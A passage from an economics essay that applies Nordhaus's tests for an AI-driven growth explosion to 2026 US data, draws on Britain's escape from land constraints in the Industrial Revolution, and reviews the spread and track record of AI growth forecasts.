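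One objection is that official statistics miss much of what people get from the internet. Nordhaus estimates that the free time people spend online was worth about 0.7% of US output in 2015, which would add only 0.04 points a year to growth over twenty years. Consumers also buy technology worth about 2.5% of output. If statisticians underestimated its growth by 10 points a year, they would underestimate total growth by 0.25 points. (The paper prints 0.025, apparently a slip.) Neither error is large enough to hide an acceleration of the kind the model predicts.

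The tests can also give false alarms. In 2000, they would have shown wages growing faster than before, productivity picking up, and the stock of computers growing 21 percentage points a year faster than output. After 2000, wage growth fell by almost half, the productivity boom faded, and the gap between growth in computers and growth in output dropped to about 6 points.

The wage test depends on Nordhaus's choice of model. With σ at 1.25, people still add a little to what machines can produce, so wages soar as machines multiply. In Hanson's model, machine workers replace people completely, and wages fall while output growth accelerates sharply. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, so slow wage growth is poor evidence against an approaching acceleration.

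### The same tests in 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy therefore grew by about 1.1% in those three months. Annual rates vary widely from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports growth of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year. The government first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, according to Santos (2026) in *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*.

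The revision reflected higher consumer spending and business investment, including data center construction. National accounts count a data center as output while companies build it, whether or not its machines ever do useful work. By the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, US investment in AI data centers has doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of output. If that had happened in a single year with only American equipment, it would have added 0.7 points to growth that year. Imported chips make the true effect smaller. To keep adding 0.7 points, investment would have to rise by the same amount every year.

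Output per hour is closer to what Nordhaus wanted to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, about its average since the late 1940s. Part of the rise comes from giving workers more equipment. If, for illustration, capital per hour grew by 2% and capital's share is 0.4, equipment accounts for 0.8 points and total factor productivity for the other 1.3, the same as Nordhaus's average for 1949 to 2014. Output per hour also tends to rise when firms cut staff or sales recover before hiring does.

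AI would hardly show up in these figures yet, even if it works as well as Korinek and colleagues assume. They estimate that AI did about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. With the cost savings from their middle scenario, that would have raised productivity by about 0.4% in total. Over two or three years, that is less than 0.2 points a year, too little to notice when a single revision can change a quarter's growth rate by 0.9 points.

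Labor's share of income has fallen, as Nordhaus's model predicts. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. *International Business Times* reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The share is lower than the 60% in the Anthropic Institute model, partly because it excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work.

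Labor's share of gross income could fall even if no machine replaces a worker. Gross income includes depreciation, and AI chips lose value quickly. If a country owns AI equipment worth 2% of a year's output and that equipment loses 30% of its value each year, its depreciation takes up 0.6% of gross income. Tariffs also count as part of gross income, so raising them lowers labor's share. Shortages can lower it too, by letting chip makers earn unusually high profits.

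Even the most generous estimate, which counts all income other than employee pay as capital income, puts capital's share at 50.4%. At half a point a year, it would take about another 60 years to reach 80%. A much faster fall in labor's share would be hard to dismiss. In the extreme Anthropic Institute scenario, labor's share drops from 60% to 45% by January 2030. If hardly any of that drop has happened yet, then to match the scenario, labor's share must now fall by more than four points a year, about nine times the rate Nordhaus found.

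Wages and information capital also look ordinary. If labor's share is falling, pay per hour is probably growing by less than the 2.1% rise in output per hour. Spending 1.4% of output a year on AI data center equipment that loses 30% of its value annually builds up a stock worth about 5% of a year's output. Private capital totals roughly three years of output, so this stock would add only one or two percentage points to information capital's share of it. By these rough calculations, most of Nordhaus's results would be the same today.

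### How Britain stopped depending on land

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of an economy speeding up. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that British growth took off because production stopped depending on land. It draws on a 2025 paper by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who fitted a growth model to centuries of British data. ("Explosive" is used loosely here, since growth stayed far below 30% a year.)

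The evidence comes from rents. After 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly. If production had needed land as much as before, land would have become scarcer and rents would have soared, but they stayed nearly flat. Suppose landowners receive 40% of income and output then quadruples. If land remains equally important, rents quadruple as well. If rents stay flat, landowners' share must have fallen to 10%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

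A fall in land's share matters because people can increase capital and population but not land. When land's share is 40%, doubling everything else raises output by 52%. When it is 10%, the same doubling raises output by 87%. The essay argues that this change was enough to cause the takeoff even without other gains in productivity.

Steam power is the obvious explanation. Before coal, much of Britain's energy came from firewood and fodder for horses, which both needed land. Cities and early industry had been growing since about 1600, but land limited their growth until steam spread around 1800. The first steam engines pumped water out of mines, which horses could already do, but the engines mattered because they didn't need land to grow fodder. Similarly, a machine worker could remove a limit on growth without doing better work than a person, although railways and factories later used steam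 for things that no horse could do.

One weakness of the inference from rents is that Britain also imported timber, cotton and food, which would have kept rents down at home. Some of its apparent independence from land therefore came from using other countries' land, and the whole world could not have escaped the limit that way.

British history supports the general mechanism of the growth models, that an economy can grow faster once it no longer needs an input that people cannot make more of. The essay contrasts this with the invention of farming, which it describes as an equally large gain in productivity, but which left production as dependent on land as before. Still, the Industrial Revolution is only one case, and it took generations.

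It leaves open whether labor's share of income will fall as land's did. The essay points out that labor has far more varied uses than farmland did and that labor's share has not fallen much in the 2020s. People might still be needed to run the AI supply chain, to do work that complements AI, or to work in fields such as healthcare that grow as people get richer.

The essay reduces the uncertainty to whether AI services can become most of the economy and whether AI and its suppliers can operate with little labor. Many researchers track the growth of AI, but the essay's author knows of no serious estimate of how much labor its supply chain uses. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a company sells AI services for $100, pays its own staff $10 and spends $60 on chips, buildings and electricity. If half of the $60 ends up as wages at its suppliers, labor's share is 40%, even though the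 company itself employs few people. An economy of such companies would still need many workers.

This seems more promising to measure than total growth, because it could fall while AI was still a small part of the economy. One country's wage data would not be enough, since most advanced chips come from abroad.

### How much warning the accounts could give

In Nordhaus's model, signs of explosive growth would appear decades ahead because capital replaces labor equally well throughout. In Hanson's basic model, there would be hardly any warning because firms buy no machine workers until the price is low enough. An economist who applied Nordhaus's tests the day before firms started buying them would find nothing unusual. In Hanson's version with gradual automation, signs might appear in the national accounts a few years ahead.

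In Jones and Tonetti's model, the outcome can stay unclear for much longer. In their business run, the path that ends in explosive growth and the path where growth fades look the same for about 75 years. Capital's share could also stay near its present level during very fast growth, as it does in their baseline.

Trammell and Korinek describe another way for that to happen. In their scenario, machines can build more machines without people, but consumer goods still need human work and σ in that sector is exactly 1. If the number of machines grows by 30% a year and capital's share is 0.4, consumption grows by 12% a year while labor's share of income from consumer goods stays at 60%. They treat this as a special case that depends on that exact value of σ. They also argue that rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it, because rising wages would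 eventually make machine workers worth buying even if the machines never improved.

A small industry can also grow very fast for years before it affects the total. A hypothetical industry that makes up 0.3% of the economy and triples every year would add 0.6 percentage points to growth in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 5.4 in the third, if it took no business from other industries. Nobody could tell in the first year whether it would keep tripling, and most industries slow down long before they reach that size.

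Weak growth in 2026 therefore fits both continued ordinary growth and explosive growth in the 2030s. It counts against models in which growth should already be accelerating, such as *GATE*, which projects 23% growth in world output in 2027 under its default settings. The strong third quarter is equally poor evidence for an explosion, because a construction boom could produce it.

In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant takes the tests more seriously. The participant argues that slow growth tends to be followed by more slow growth, so about 40 years of relative stagnation might delay the explosion on Roodman's long-run curve by at least 20 to 40 years. On this kind of economic evidence alone, the participant would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%. The argument is reasonable if growth depends mainly on past growth,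 but it leaves out what AI can now do. The participant also thinks Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly recent data and a very particular view of technology.

### Growth forecasts and their record

Growth forecasts differ far more than the data do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The other two are 18 points, from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh, and 30 points, from *GATE*.

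The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In his calculation, AI can affect 20% of tasks, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labor cost of each one, and labor is a little under 60% of total costs. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek reach a higher estimate by assuming that AI makes office workers 30% more productive. Those workers do about 60% of the economy's work by value, so output rises by 18% over ten years. In their estimate, faster innovation adds another percentage point of growth a year.

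Korinek and Suh instead assume that machines learn to do all work within 20 years, and *GATE* also moves toward full automation. The gap between 2.8 and 18 is therefore mostly between forecasters who assume AI will help with some tasks and those who ask what happens if it takes over all of them. Cunningham also quotes Ege Erdil, *GATE*'s lead author, who does not himself expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the highest and lowest forecasts are nearly a quadrillion dollars apart by 2035.

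Most economists expect AI to improve without making growth much faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predict that AI will be far more capable by 2030 but that US growth will stay close to its historical trend. They give a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they think could raise growth a great deal. Some economists expect a large rise in growth later, including Harvard's Eric Maskin, who told a Kent Clark Center panel that AI will most likely raise growth rates very substantially, but that this may take more than ten years.

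Forecasts about AI itself have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores predictions from the previous 18 months. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

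Not all the errors were this large. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Todd also admits that one prediction, $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

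These scores are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of AI's abilities, but they are much weaker evidence about growth. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and so far they have been right. They could underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about the economy, because output also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and on the tasks it cannot do. On adoption, Todd's review reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. That is already more than the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected firms to automate in a decade, though assisting with a task saves less labor than automating it.
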